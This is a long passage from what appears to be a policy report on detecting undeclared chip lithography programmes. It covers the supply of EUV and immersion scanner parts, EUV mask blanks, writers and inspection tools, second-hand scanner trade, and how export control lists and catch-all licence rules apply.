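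The mirrors are usually coated by sputtering, in which ions strike a plate of molybdenum or silicon and knock atoms loose, which settle on the mirror as it passes. The machine switches between the plates about a hundred times. The films must be thicker where light arrives at a slant (the 2026 calculation has pairs of films 10.5 nanometres thick at 48 degrees), so each mirror needs its own coating recipe. For the collector mirrors of an early ASML scanner, Feigl gives the permitted error in film thickness as 0.015 nanometres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Those mirrors still reflected only 64 to 65 per cent of the light. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, can coat EUV mirrors up to 66 centimetres across. The machine builder Bühler counts optiX fab, Feigl's company in Jena, among the few that work at this precision.

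All of these machines have other buyers, and a single coater or ion-beam machine can finish the mirrors for many scanners, so counting the machines is of little use. A better sign is one customer buying a large coater, an ion-beam machine and low-expansion blanks within a few years. Mirror makers must also test the coating with 13.5-nanometre light, usually at a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces intense light) or with a small plasma source. A group that regularly books synchrotron time to measure large curved mirrors at 13.5 nanometres is worth asking about.

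### Light sources and their parts

ASML's tin-droplet source is a laser-produced plasma source. Two laser pulses hit each droplet, one to expand it and one to heat it to about 220,000 degrees, and the collector gathers the light. The most revealing purchase is the main laser, an infrared carbon dioxide laser. Metal workshops also cut steel with carbon dioxide lasers, so the type alone proves little, but few workshops need one that fires tens of thousands of short pulses a second at an average power of tens of kilowatts. Trumpf built its version specially for this job.

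Repeat orders for collectors suggest that an EUV machine is in regular use. The collector faces the plasma and the tin debris, so Soufli and colleagues expected it to wear out sooner than the projection mirrors. A laboratory that only wants to demonstrate EUV light can manage with one collector, but someone who exposes wafers every day needs replacements.

The discharge source reported in China in 2025 uses only a modest laser, which vaporises the tin before an electric current heats it. Chinese reports called the design simpler, smaller, cheaper and more efficient than ASML's. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* calls this somewhat true. The source needs electrodes, capacitors and switches for the current, a debris filter, and usually a collector made of nested metal shells, which the light strikes at a shallow angle and which need no multilayer coating. A good workshop could make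 most of these parts itself, and a searcher who watches only for the carbon dioxide laser would miss a scanner with a discharge source.

Laboratories also buy or build weak EUV sources to test resist and inspect masks, so the specified power helps distinguish these from production sources. The 15-watt Langdao source would suit laboratory work, while production takes hundreds of watts. An accelerator that makes EUV light needs none of these parts, and a search of buildings is more likely to find it than tracking purchases.

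### Parts for immersion scanners

An immersion scanner has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen groups. China lags in two of these groups, the projection lens and the light source, according to TNW. The light source is an excimer laser that produces 193-nanometre light from a mixture including argon and fluorine. Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton dominate the market for these lasers. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that such a source is easy to build but hard to keep stable at high power.

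Eye surgeons use lasers of the same wavelength to reshape the cornea, but at far lower power and with a much wider spread of wavelengths. A scanner needs an extremely narrow spread because its lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance. Power and spread of wavelengths together distinguish the two uses quite clearly.

The lens needs material that stays clear at 193 nanometres through billions of laser pulses. Most of the lens is fused silica, a very pure silicon dioxide glass. Some elements are calcium fluoride crystals, which withstand the intense light better. Camera and microscope makers also buy calcium fluoride, but in smaller pieces. Large discs free of internal strain, with guaranteed behaviour under 193-nanometre pulses, have few uses outside lithography.

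The ASML scanners already in China are the main source of confusion, because they use the same lasers as undeclared machines and need spare parts for them. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so some of the spares may sit in storage for years. A searcher has to compare orders for lasers and laser parts with the number of scanners that could be using them, which requires an accurate count of those scanners.

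### Which purchases are worth watching

The table gives each item a score of 0 (no), 1 (partly) or 2 (yes) on each of the four properties. These are rough judgements, and another reader might change some of them by a point.

| Item | Few makers | Few other uses | Hard to replace | Amount stands out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished EUV projection mirrors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Finished immersion projection lenses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
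| EUV collector mirrors | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| High-power pulsed carbon dioxide lasers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Low-expansion glass to an EUV specification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Excimer lasers built for lithography | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Calcium fluoride and fused silica for 193-nanometre lenses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Large high-precision sputter coaters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Interferometers accurate to a fraction of a nanometre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
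| Ion-beam figuring machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Electrodes and power supplies for discharge sources | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The items at the top of the table are also the ones a searcher is least likely to see on an invoice. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so a Chinese builder can't place an ordinary order for a finished mirror or lens and has to find a used one or make one. If it makes one, the traceable purchases are the glass and the machines further down the table, and each of those orders is easier to explain away. Refused enquiries for the top items may therefore be more informative than completed sales of the rest.

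Purchases of glass and optics are useful to watch because they come early. Reuters, citing Zeiss, reports that the mirrors take months to make, and Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that the complete optics for ASML's newest EUV model take about a year. A first-time maker would take longer and spoil more mirror blanks, so it could order the glass several years before it has a working scanner.

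### Telling innocent buyers from scanner builders

Telescope builders buy the most low-expansion glass. The main mirror of Europe's Extremely Large Telescope in Chile has 798 segments, each 1.45 metres across, according to Tech Briefs. Schott made 949 blanks for the mirror, according to Barbour Product Search's *SCHOTT produces final segment blanks for world's largest telescope mirror*.

A scanner needs very little glass by comparison. Each machine has six projection mirrors and perhaps four others, so a prototype might take 30 blanks, including a generous allowance for spoiled ones. The size of a telescope order therefore can't rule out diversion, because the glass for several scanners would be a tiny share of it. Each segment of the Chilean telescope is wide enough to yield four half-metre discs, so a dozen segments, just over 1 per cent of the order, would cover the projection mirrors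 of eight scanners if the segments were thick enough. The segments are far too large to use in a scanner uncut, and an inspector can check for missing ones by counting those in the telescope and among the spares.

A mirror's specifications are a better guide to whether it is meant for a scanner or a satellite. According to Reimann's slides, if a space mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, its largest bump would be two centimetres high, 200 times the height for an EUV mirror. Satellite builders also want light mirrors, and Schott can remove up to 80 per cent of a Zerodur blank's weight. A scanner mirror stays thick so that its mounting doesn't bend it. A buyer who asks for half-metre blanks that are solid, stiff and suitable for polishing to a tenth of a nanometre probably isn't building a satellite camera.

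Mirrors for telescopes that observe the sun in extreme ultraviolet light are harder to tell apart from lithography mirrors. NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory carries several of these telescopes, and Soufli and colleagues' laboratory checked the roughness of their Zerodur mirrors with the same methods it used on lithography optics. The multilayer coatings are also of the same general kind. It is easy to believe that a few small mirrors are for a solar telescope if the buyer names a mission with a launch date, but harder to believe this of a steady order for larger mirrors.

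Synchrotron facilities also buy very exact mirrors. A ZEISS brochure lists the usual materials as aluminium or copper with a nickel coating, and single-crystal silicon where the beam is hot. Silicon mirrors are therefore unlikely to be projection mirrors. But Soufli and colleagues report that builders have used silicon and silicon carbide for the collector and the other mirrors between the source and the mask, so an order for silicon mirrors could still be for a scanner.

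SCHOTT says Zerodur is also used in aircraft gyroscopes, measuring machines and equipment that positions wafers. Most gyroscope parts are small, which helps distinguish them from scanner parts. Orders for wafer-positioning equipment are harder to distinguish because scanners also need that equipment.

The buyer's name is of limited help, because an institute that builds scanners can also buy the same equipment for other work. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which Reuters' sources credit with getting EUV light into the Shenzhen prototype's optics, also makes mirrors for telescopes and satellites. It could have bought a coater or an ion-beam machine intending to use it for astronomy, then later used it for lithography.

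### How to watch purchases

Supplier reports are the most direct method. An agreement could require the few firms at the top of the table to report every sale and every serious enquiry, with the size, tolerance and working temperature the customer asked for. Enquiries matter because they come before any purchase and show what the customer lacks. But suppliers have a commercial reason to keep quiet about customers, and a firm in the builder's own country would probably not report at all.

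Supplier reports can also be used to check the ASML registry. Zeiss says it has delivered more than 300 EUV optical systems. That figure is consistent with ASML's total of 340 scanners but too imprecise for an audit. Exact yearly numbers from Zeiss, with spares listed separately, would show whether any set of optics had gone somewhere other than a scanner on ASML's list.

Customs data cover far more trade in far less detail. Nikkei Asia used Chinese customs records to calculate that Chinese chipmakers bought nearly $34 billion of equipment from Japan between 2020 and 2024, which is good evidence of stockpiling. But a loose EUV mirror would not stand out, because international customs codes put it in the same six-digit class as loose mirrors and prisms for ordinary instruments. The only clues would be the price and the buyer's name, where a country releases them. Purchases inside China don't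 appear in customs data.

The buyer named on a customs form or invoice may also be several steps up the supply chain from the scanner maker. The China Project's *China's semiconductor industry can't quit German optics* (2023) found that SMEE listed Chinese firms as its optics suppliers, while those firms bought heavily abroad. One of them, Focuslight, made over 30 per cent of its purchases in the first half of 2021 from its four largest suppliers, Trumpf, Jenoptik, Rogers Germany and the American company Coherent. Another, MLOptic, bought from two German optics firms and from Ohara. A searcher who watched only SMEE's own imports would have missed these purchases. They don't prove that any given part went into a scanner, though, because both Chinese firms also have customers outside lithography.

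Company disclosures are becoming less useful for identifying suppliers. Two other Chinese optics firms that The China Project examined had once named their foreign suppliers, including Schott and Corning. Their more recent annual reports gave the value of purchases from their top five suppliers but not the names.

End-user checks try to establish where an item ended up. The seller or an export authority asks the buyer for a signed statement of use and may later visit to see the item in place. Visits work well for a coater, which stays in one room for years, but badly for glass, because a polished mirror shows little sign of which blank it came from unless the maker has marked it. To check glass, an inspector would need a record of every blank, including spoiled ones, and could then compare the weight of glass bought with the weight of mirrors and scrap.

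### What second-hand parts and intermediaries hid

Reuters described purchases for the Shenzhen prototype that would have escaped most of these checks. Two people who knew the project said the team took components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through networks of intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype contained export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, the two Japanese scanner makers. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

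Reuters supported part of its account with listings on Alibaba Auction, an online platform, which showed that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Its anonymous sources added that international banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment. These sales are often ordinary, since plants that make simple chips buy old scanners to use. But industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign chip equipment to study how it fits together. In the Shenzhen project, about 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines.

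Supplier reports would not have caught a sale by a former owner, because the manufacturer wasn't the seller. A scanner that entered China legally ten years ago appears in that year's customs data as a scanner for a chip plant. If one Chinese company later sells it to another at auction, the sale leaves no customs record. An end-user check would have stopped at the intermediary unless someone asked where the goods went next. It isn't publicly known whether an intelligence service noticed any of these purchases.

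Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. That fits the scores in the table and suggests that controls on the hardest parts held while easier parts got through. Gilli and colleagues doubt that access to parts helps China much anyway, because the know-how for making them work together is mostly unwritten and spread across thousands of people. But their argument is about machines that can compete with ASML's, and a state that wanted only a few thousand wafers could manage with much worse ones.

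Closing the gap would require tracking used machines after their first sale, including DUV machines, which an EUV registry leaves out. The record would need separate serial numbers for the lens, the laser and the stages, because a builder may want only one of them. Owners would report every resale and show proof when they scrapped a machine. In the meantime, auction sites are easy to monitor, and investigators could check whether each old scanner sold there turns up in a working plant. Some never will, for innocent reasons such as the buyer wanting spare parts.

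Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner shows how such a record could work. It uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times, and industry insiders told the newspaper that such lenses were available second-hand in China. If all 12 scanners planned for 2026 have one, 12 lenses must have come out of older scanners or someone's stock of spares. Chip plants seldom replace a projection lens, so 12 missing from a complete list would stand out. Whoever held that list could estimate Yuliangsheng's output without seeing its machines, until the company switched to a Chinese lens.

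## Watching for EUV masks and the machines that make and check them

An EUV scanner can't print a chip without EUV masks. Each mask carries the pattern for one layer of one chip design, so every new or revised design needs new masks. A builder therefore keeps ordering masks for as long as its scanners run, whereas it stops ordering projection mirrors once the machines are complete.

EUV masks also have a partly separate supply chain. The mask for an immersion DUV scanner is a transparent quartz plate with the pattern in a thin chromium film, and light shines through the gaps in the film. An EUV mask is a mirror, and few firms can make one.

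### The layers of an EUV mask

An EUV mask is a square plate of low-expansion glass, six inches (152 millimetres) across and about six millimetres thick. A conducting film on the back, often chromium nitride, lets the scanner hold the plate by electrostatic force. The front has the same kind of multilayer mirror as the scanner's optics. A capping layer a few nanometres thick, usually ruthenium, protects the mirror. The top layer is an absorber, typically a tantalum compound about 60 nanometres thick. The mask maker etches the chip pattern into the absorber, so the bare areas reflect light towards the wafer and the rest absorb it.

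Light that struck the mask head-on would return the way it came, so the scanner sends it in at an angle of about 6 degrees. At that angle, an absorber 60 nanometres tall casts a shadow about 6 nanometres long. *Mitigating Mask 3D Effects in Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (Cao and Lin, 2025) reviews this and other effects of the mask's thickness, which reduce image contrast. Mask designers adjust the pattern to compensate, and the adjustments depend on the scanner's optics. An inspector with a mask's pattern data might therefore be able to tell whether the mask was meant for an ASML machine.

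The mask is in focus on the wafer, so a defect on it can print in every exposure. A particle on top of the mirror blocks light. A bump or pit underneath is harder to find because it bends the mirror's films without making them darker. If a bump raises the films by 3.4 nanometres, a quarter of the wavelength, the light reflected there comes back half a wavelength out of step and can cancel the light around it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *基于同步辐射极紫外光源的掩模缺陷表征技术*, a Chinese review of mask inspection with synchrotron light, write that nobody can yet make a mask without defects. They put the industry's limit at three defects smaller than 50 nanometres on each mask.

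### From blank to scanner

The mask starts as a blank, which has all the layers but no pattern. HOYA and AGC, both Japanese, are the only firms that supply EUV blanks for mass production, according to *EUV mask technologies* (2024). QYResearch's *EUV光罩基板的全球市場* estimates 2024 sales of EUV blanks at $259 million, while Valuates Reports' *EUV Mask Blanks Market Size to Reach USD 1.36 Billion by 2031* (2025) gives $591 million. Assuming a blank costs between $50,000 and $100,000, those totals imply about 2,600 to 12,000 blanks a year.

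The two firms' shares are also unclear. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* gives AGC more than 59 per cent, while HOYA's *Review of Operations* describes HOYA as the primary supplier for the most advanced EUV processes. Market reports cannot replace the two firms' own sales records. HOYA has a plant in Singapore and is adding another next to it, due to open in its 2028 financial year, so Japanese export records alone would not cover its sales.

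The mask maker coats the blank with resist and draws the pattern with electrons. Older machines use a single beam that stamps one small shape after another, so complicated patterns take longer. A multi-beam writer splits the beam into 262,000 parts and switches each on or off as the mask moves underneath, so every pattern takes the same time. Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026) report in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* that the latest machine from their Austrian company, IMS Nanofabrication, has 590,000 beams. NuFlare, in Japan, is the only other supplier.

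After etching and cleaning, the mask maker looks for defects. According to the patent-search company Patsnap, inspection tools that use DUV light can resolve lines of about 60 nanometres on the mask, which correspond to 15 nanometres on the wafer. Electron-beam tools resolve finer detail but cannot image the lower films of the mirror. Actinic inspection uses the same 13.5-nanometre light as the scanner, so it finds the defects that will print. The Japanese company Lasertec (2025) launched the first such tool for patterned masks in 2019. It now sells one three times as fast, which chip plants use to check masks on arrival and at intervals afterwards.

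A repair tool then removes or fills the defects, and a microscope from Zeiss shows the image each repaired spot would form in a scanner. ZEISS's *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026) states that all the leading chipmakers use this microscope. Finally, the plant may fit a pellicle, a thin membrane that sits above the mask and keeps dust out of focus. The light crosses the pellicle twice, so a membrane that transmits 90 per cent on each pass leaves 81 per cent. A plant with a weak light source may therefore go without one.

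The table takes most of its suppliers from VerWey's list.

| Item | Suppliers | What an order would show |
|---|---|---|
| EUV mask blanks | HOYA, AGC | The buyer is making EUV masks, and can make no more than the number of blanks |
| Multi-beam writers | IMS, NuFlare | The buyer is making advanced masks, for EUV or DUV |
| Actinic inspection of patterned masks | Lasertec | The buyer uses EUV masks regularly |
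| Actinic review microscopes | Zeiss | The buyer repairs EUV masks and wants them good enough for chips |
| Repair tools | Zeiss, Bruker, Hitachi | The buyer is making advanced masks of either kind |
| EUV pellicles | ASML, Teledyne DALSA, S&S Tech | The buyer wants clean masks over long runs, which suggests production |

There are few legitimate customers. In May 2025 the Chinese trade site Laoyaoba counted five chipmakers using EUV in volume production (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron) and expected Japan's Rapidus to become the sixth. Specialist mask makers and research institutes also buy EUV blanks. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together accounted for almost 80 per cent of Lasertec's sales in the year to June 2025, according to figures on the data site Envalith.

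Orders for inspection tools also give early notice. Lasertec had unfilled orders worth 322.9 billion yen in August 2026, according to Quartr's *Lasertec Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That is about 1.4 times its annual sales, so a new customer probably appears in its order book a year or more before the inspection tool arrives. Japan, Austria and Germany together could report most of the sales that might reveal an undeclared machine. Japan has both makers of mask blanks, as well as Lasertec and NuFlare.

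### How many masks a laboratory and a plant need

The number of blanks follows from how many designs a plant makes:

blanks = designs × EUV layers × copies × (1 + share of masks remade) ÷ yield

Copies are the identical masks that the plant keeps for each layer. The share remade allows for corrections to a design after the first test chips. Yield is the share of blanks that become usable masks. The table's EUV mask yield of 91 per cent and its average of 12.14 hours to write a mask with a multi-beam writer come from a survey of mask makers (TMCnet, 2020). Its 30 hours for the older kind of writer is an estimate that Elmar Platzgummer of IMS gave in an interview in *Deploying Multi Beam Mask Writers* (LaPedus, 2016).

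The laboratory in the table makes ten masks a year for test patterns. The other rows assume that 30 per cent of masks need remaking. The plant with five designs has two copies of each mask, and the small run has one copy of each.

| User | Usable masks | Blanks | Days on one multi-beam writer | Days on one older writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory printing test patterns | 10 | 11 | 6 | 14 |
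| Small run of one design, 20 EUV layers | 26 | 29 | 15 | 36 |
| Plant with five designs, 15 EUV layers each | 195 | 215 | 109 | 269 |
| Plant with five designs, 25 EUV layers each | 325 | 358 | 181 | 448 |

A commercial plant is easy to tell from a laboratory because it needs 20 to 30 times as many mask blanks. A small production run is much harder to tell apart, because the number of masks depends on the number of designs, not the number of wafers. A state that wanted ten thousand AI chips of a single design would need 29 blanks, and a busy laboratory could plausibly order that many. On the estimate above, the order would also be at most about 1 per cent of the world's yearly supply, so only the buyer's name would stand out.

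A first-time mask maker would spoil far more blanks. At a yield of 30 per cent, the small run would need 87 blanks and the laboratory 34. A buyer who reorders blanks much faster than its published research would require may be learning to make masks for chips.

Mask writers are a weaker sign than blanks, because a single multi-beam machine could make the larger plant's masks in half a year. Two of the older machines would also be enough. Platzgummer sells the newer kind and had a reason to make the gap in writing time look wide, but the gap has grown for the newest chips, and Trojer and colleagues now put it at more than ten times. At 120 hours a mask, the plant with five designs would keep three to five older writers busy for a year.

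A laboratory may not need a mask writer to make the masks for a secret scanner's first EUV images. It could write them on an ordinary university electron-beam machine. Writing time is at least the electron dose times the exposed area, divided by the beam current. The full pattern area of a mask is 137 square centimetres. If a research machine delivers a billionth of an ampere and the resist needs 200 microcoulombs per square centimetre over half the area, a full mask takes at least 159 days. On the same assumptions, a test pattern of one square centimetre takes at least 28 hours.

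### What mask orders would miss

Multi-beam mask writers are an ambiguous sign of EUV work because they also make masks for immersion scanners. Tekscend Photomask (2024) announced Europe's first, in Dresden, for uses ranging from advanced optical lithography to EUV. *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market* (Silicon Semiconductor) also reports that 88 per cent of industry specialists surveyed in 2025 predicted that purchases of multi-beam writers would rise over the next three years. SMIC's multipatterning could explain a Chinese order for one just as well as a secret EUV scanner could.

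A state can also skip actinic inspection and instead expose a wafer, then look for flaws that recur at the same place in every exposure. Specialists surveyed for *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) estimated that only 30 per cent of EUV masks went through actinic inspection in 2023, and predicted 63 per cent for 2026. Most masks in commercial plants in 2023 were evidently good enough without it.

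Skipping actinic inspection lowers the yield of AI chips more than that of phone chips. An H100 nearly fills the largest area that a scanner can expose at once, so a fatal defect on the mask ruins every chip, whereas the same defect on a mask with a hundred small chips ruins one in a hundred. But large AI chips have spare cores, so a defect confined to one core does little harm. A state that needed only a few thousand chips could probably use defective masks and throw away most of its wafers, and it would never appear in Lasertec's order book. Gilli and colleagues recommend concentrating export controls on actinic inspection tools, which makes more sense for slowing a commercial rival than for finding a small secret programme.

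Monitoring new sales would also miss blanks that were stockpiled earlier. A blank weighs about a third of a kilogram, so a supply for the larger plant in the table weighs under 120 kilograms and is easy to store. Investigators therefore have to check several years of HOYA's and AGC's sales, starting with Chinese customers that once had an innocent reason to buy, such as SMIC, which ordered an EUV scanner that never left the Netherlands.

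Tracking masks is almost useless for finding undeclared immersion scanners, because a Chinese immersion scanner can use the same kind of mask as the ASML machines beside it. A plant that adds one may not change its mask orders at all. The volume of ordinary masks is also huge. Ten mask makers reported 558,834 masks in the year to June 2020, nearly all for DUV and older scanners. HOYA's sales of DUV blanks to China are growing, which could mean more domestic scanners, more multipatterning on ASML scanners, or more chip designs.

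### Chinese work on blanks, writers and inspection

China has shown less publicly on blanks than on any other step. Market Publishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* lists a Chinese company, Changzhou Fusion New Material, among the makers of mask blanks, but that is not evidence that it makes EUV blanks. Chinese groups that learn to coat EUV mirrors will have part of the skill needed, but they will also have to keep out particles that print when they are on a mask. The same particles hardly matter on a projection mirror, because it is out of focus.

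The Chinese machine closest to a mask writer is Xizhi, an electron-beam tool that Hangzhou promoted in 2025. eHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) describes it as a tool for quantum chips, built at a Zhejiang University institute. According to TrendForce, export controls had kept leading Chinese institutes from buying similar machines. The finest lines on an EUV mask are about 52 nanometres wide, several times wider than those Xizhi draws, so Xizhi may be precise enough for small test masks. Writing a full mask would probably take it far too long, and it would have to keep the pattern accurate across more than ten centimetres.

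Inspection is further along. Zhang and colleagues explain that most commercial inspection tools use a discharge source, which American export rules keep out of China. The Harbin Institute of Technology has built one, but Zhang's group considers it far from commercial use. Its plasma drifts, which makes the light unsteady, and tin from the source can land on the mask.

They favour synchrotron light, which is steady and clean, and describe a platform their institute is building at the Shanghai synchrotron. It first scans the mask with a wide beam and looks for faint light scattered to the side, which only a defect produces. A second set of optics then magnifies the suspect spot. The wide first scan matters because a microscope at the Advanced Light Source in California, with a field of view 30 micrometres across, would need about 19 million images to cover a whole mask.

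The Shanghai platform has so far resolved 48-nanometre lines on six-inch EUV masks. Its design target is 20 nanometres, and the Californian microscope has reached 22. The platform can already resolve the 52-nanometre lines on a mask for a standard EUV scanner, although defects can be much smaller than the lines. Patsnap also cites a 2026 disclosure by the Chinese Academy of Sciences on EUV mask inspection, so the work is continuing.

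A synchrotron is too large and too busy with other research to check masks for a chip plant every day. Zhang and colleagues report that Shanghai is also building a compact accelerator source. A Swiss design for the same job would occupy 12 by 5 metres, small enough to fit in a chip plant. If the Shanghai version works, a Chinese plant could inspect its masks without buying anything from Lasertec, and monitors would need to look for the accelerator instead.

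For now, the synchrotron's visitors are the better lead. Six-inch masks may point to production, because that is the standard size for production masks and a group that only wanted to study defects could use smaller samples. Zhang and colleagues don't name the maker of the masks they examined. An investigator could ask HOYA and AGC whether they sold the blanks. If neither has a record of the sale, someone in China may already be making blanks.

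## Using export control lists to see who is buying what

An investigator can only ask HOYA and AGC about their sales, but an export authority can require them to answer. Governments that control exports publish lists of goods that need a licence to be shipped abroad. Each licence application names the item, the buyer, the final user and the stated purpose. Officials use the applications mainly to decide whether to block sales, but over the years they also become a record of who wants scanner parts.

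A searcher can learn more from a refused export licence application than from a completed sale, as with a refused enquiry to a supplier. A serious buyer who is refused will probably try another seller. Customs officers who seize a crate and open it learn which freight agent handled it and where it was really going, which may differ from the address on the invoice.

Licence application records are incomplete because sellers don't apply when they know they will be refused. A total ban stops more sales than a licence requirement, but it leaves officials with fewer applications to read.

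### Which scanners and mask goods need a licence

Most export control lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common controls for arms and for civilian goods with military uses. Each member writes the common list into its own law. The EU copies it into Annex I of its dual-use regulation (2021/821), and the United States copies it into the Commerce Control List, where lithography equipment falls under entry 3B001. China is not a member, but Russia is, and it can block any addition because the group works by consensus.

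The United States, Japan and the Netherlands therefore acted outside the group. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write that the three reportedly reached an informal deal in January 2023, whose details remain secret. Each then published its own rules. Japan's cover 23 kinds of equipment, including machines that inspect EUV masks, so Lasertec needs a Japanese licence to sell one to China. The Dutch rules took effect in September 2023, and the government extended them to more immersion scanners a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added chipmaking equipment to 3B001 in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

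Entry 3B001 covers any scanner whose wavelength is shorter than 193 nanometres, whether it uses light or X-rays. That includes every EUV machine, however poorly it performs, and would include an X-ray scanner of the kind Substrate wants to build. An agreement on undeclared tools could use the same wording.

Immersion scanners work at 193 nanometres exactly, so the lists identify them by the smallest feature they can print:

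smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and is 1.35 for the best immersion scanners. K reflects how hard the chipmaker pushes the process, and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. The control applies to scanners with a calculated resolution of 45 nanometres or less. Wassenaar set K at 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres for the best immersion scanners, so none of them were controlled. The 2023 rules cover immersion scanners because they lowered K to 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres.

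The scanner must also meet a limit on overlay, measured on one machine using the same wafer stage for both layers, which gives a lower figure than overlay between two machines. The Dutch limit was 1.5 nanometres in 2023 and has been 2.4 since September 2024. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, explains that existing controls bar only the best immersion scanners from the whole of China, while bans on the rest apply to particular companies.

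Dry scanners, which have no water under the lens, fall outside 3B001 because the formula gives 52 nanometres at their numerical aperture of 0.93. In *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023, SemiAnalysis calculates that a dry 193-nanometre scanner could still print the finest wiring of a 7-nanometre-class chip if the plant applied the thin-film method of multipatterning twice, to get four lines from one. This would cost more and need very accurate overlay. A state short of immersion scanners might accept those drawbacks, and licence files would show little of its dry scanner purchases.

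Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories*, a distributor's copy of the US control list, has separate entries for masks, including EUV mask blanks with a molybdenum and silicon mirror. It also covers electron-beam machines that draw directly on the wafer with a beam of 15 nanometres or less, which helps explain why Chinese institutes could not buy machines like Xizhi. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (September 2024), a further rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, added EUV masks and brought US controls closer to those of partner countries.

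### How "specially designed" brings in parts

3B001 covers listed machines and their "specially designed" components, so whether most scanner parts need a licence depends on the definition of that phrase. Under the American definition, a part qualifies if it gives the listed machine its controlled performance or if its maker developed it for use in that machine. Bolts and washers are always exempt, as is a part with the same function, performance and fit as one already in production for an uncontrolled product. A part can also be exempt if its developers intended it from the start for both controlled and uncontrolled machines and have documents from the time to prove it.

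Disputes over whether a part is "specially designed" for a controlled scanner depend on design records. A mirror polished for an EUV scanner has no uncontrolled equivalent, so its maker has little basis for claiming it is exempt. The laser in an immersion scanner is less clear, because dry scanners also use 193-nanometre lasers. If one model runs in both, the seller has a fair case that it needs no licence under 3B001, and the licensing authority may never receive an application. Neither Wassenaar nor the EU regulation defines "specially designed", so two European authorities can reach different answers about the same part.

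The table shows which goods have an entry of their own, apart from the rule on components.

| Item | Own entry? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| EUV masks, mask blanks, pellicles and resist | Yes | Resist for 193 nanometres is in a much weaker category |
| Machines that inspect EUV masks | Yes | Covers blanks and patterned masks |
| Machines that coat EUV mask blanks | Yes | Since 2023 |
| Pulsed carbon dioxide lasers | Yes | Above a few kilowatts, so the laser for a tin-droplet source qualifies |
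| Ion-beam figuring machines | Mostly | Computer-controlled, with four or more axes |
| Large curved mirrors | Mostly | Wider than 40 centimetres, very smooth, low expansion |
| Excimer lasers at 193 nanometres | No | The entry starts at 500 watts, several times what a scanner uses |
| Machines that coat scanner mirrors | No | The entry for sputtering machines starts at 15 micrometres an hour, far too fast for these films |
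| Low-expansion glass | No | |
| Wafer and mask stages | No | |

The "no" rows include some of the best early signs, such as low-expansion glass, which usually crosses borders without a licence. Mask blanks and projection mirrors carry the same kind of film, but the 2023 entry names only the machines that coat masks, so licence files could show a builder's order for a mask coater but not for a mirror coater. A stage or a laser can still need a licence as a specially designed component of the scanner, but that rule can't cover a coater, because it never becomes part of the scanner.

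The lists also have a gap for less accurate machines. Every EUV scanner is listed, so a mirror made for a Chinese one is covered just like a mirror made for ASML's. But a Chinese immersion scanner with overlay worse than 2.4 nanometres doesn't meet 3B001, so its parts don't either. Nobody has published reliable overlay figures for Yuliangsheng's machines. Parts for a builder's first, inaccurate scanners may leave the fewest records.

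### When unlisted goods need a licence

A catch-all rule requires a licence because of who will use the goods or for what. The American one for scanner builders is section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations. A seller needs a licence if all of these are true:

1. American law applies to the item, because it is in the United States, was made there, or has enough American content or technology behind it.
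2. The item is somewhere on the Commerce Control List, even in a weak category.
3. It is going to China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a company with its headquarters there.
4. The seller knows that someone will use it to develop or produce chipmaking equipment or parts for it.

The second condition matters most for a search. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the official online text, uses the label EAR99 for goods that are not on the list. Ordinary low-expansion glass is EAR99. Another part of the same section covers plants that make advanced chips and applies even to EAR99 goods, so American cleaning fluid for SMIC's most advanced line needs a licence. American glass for a scanner laboratory may not need one, unless the government has put the laboratory on its Entity List of restricted companies.

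"Knows" includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller avoided finding out. The government can also tell a company in writing that it needs a licence. Because Reuters has described the Shenzhen project, a firm that sells optical machines to anyone linked with it would struggle to claim ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight warning signs that exporters should look for.

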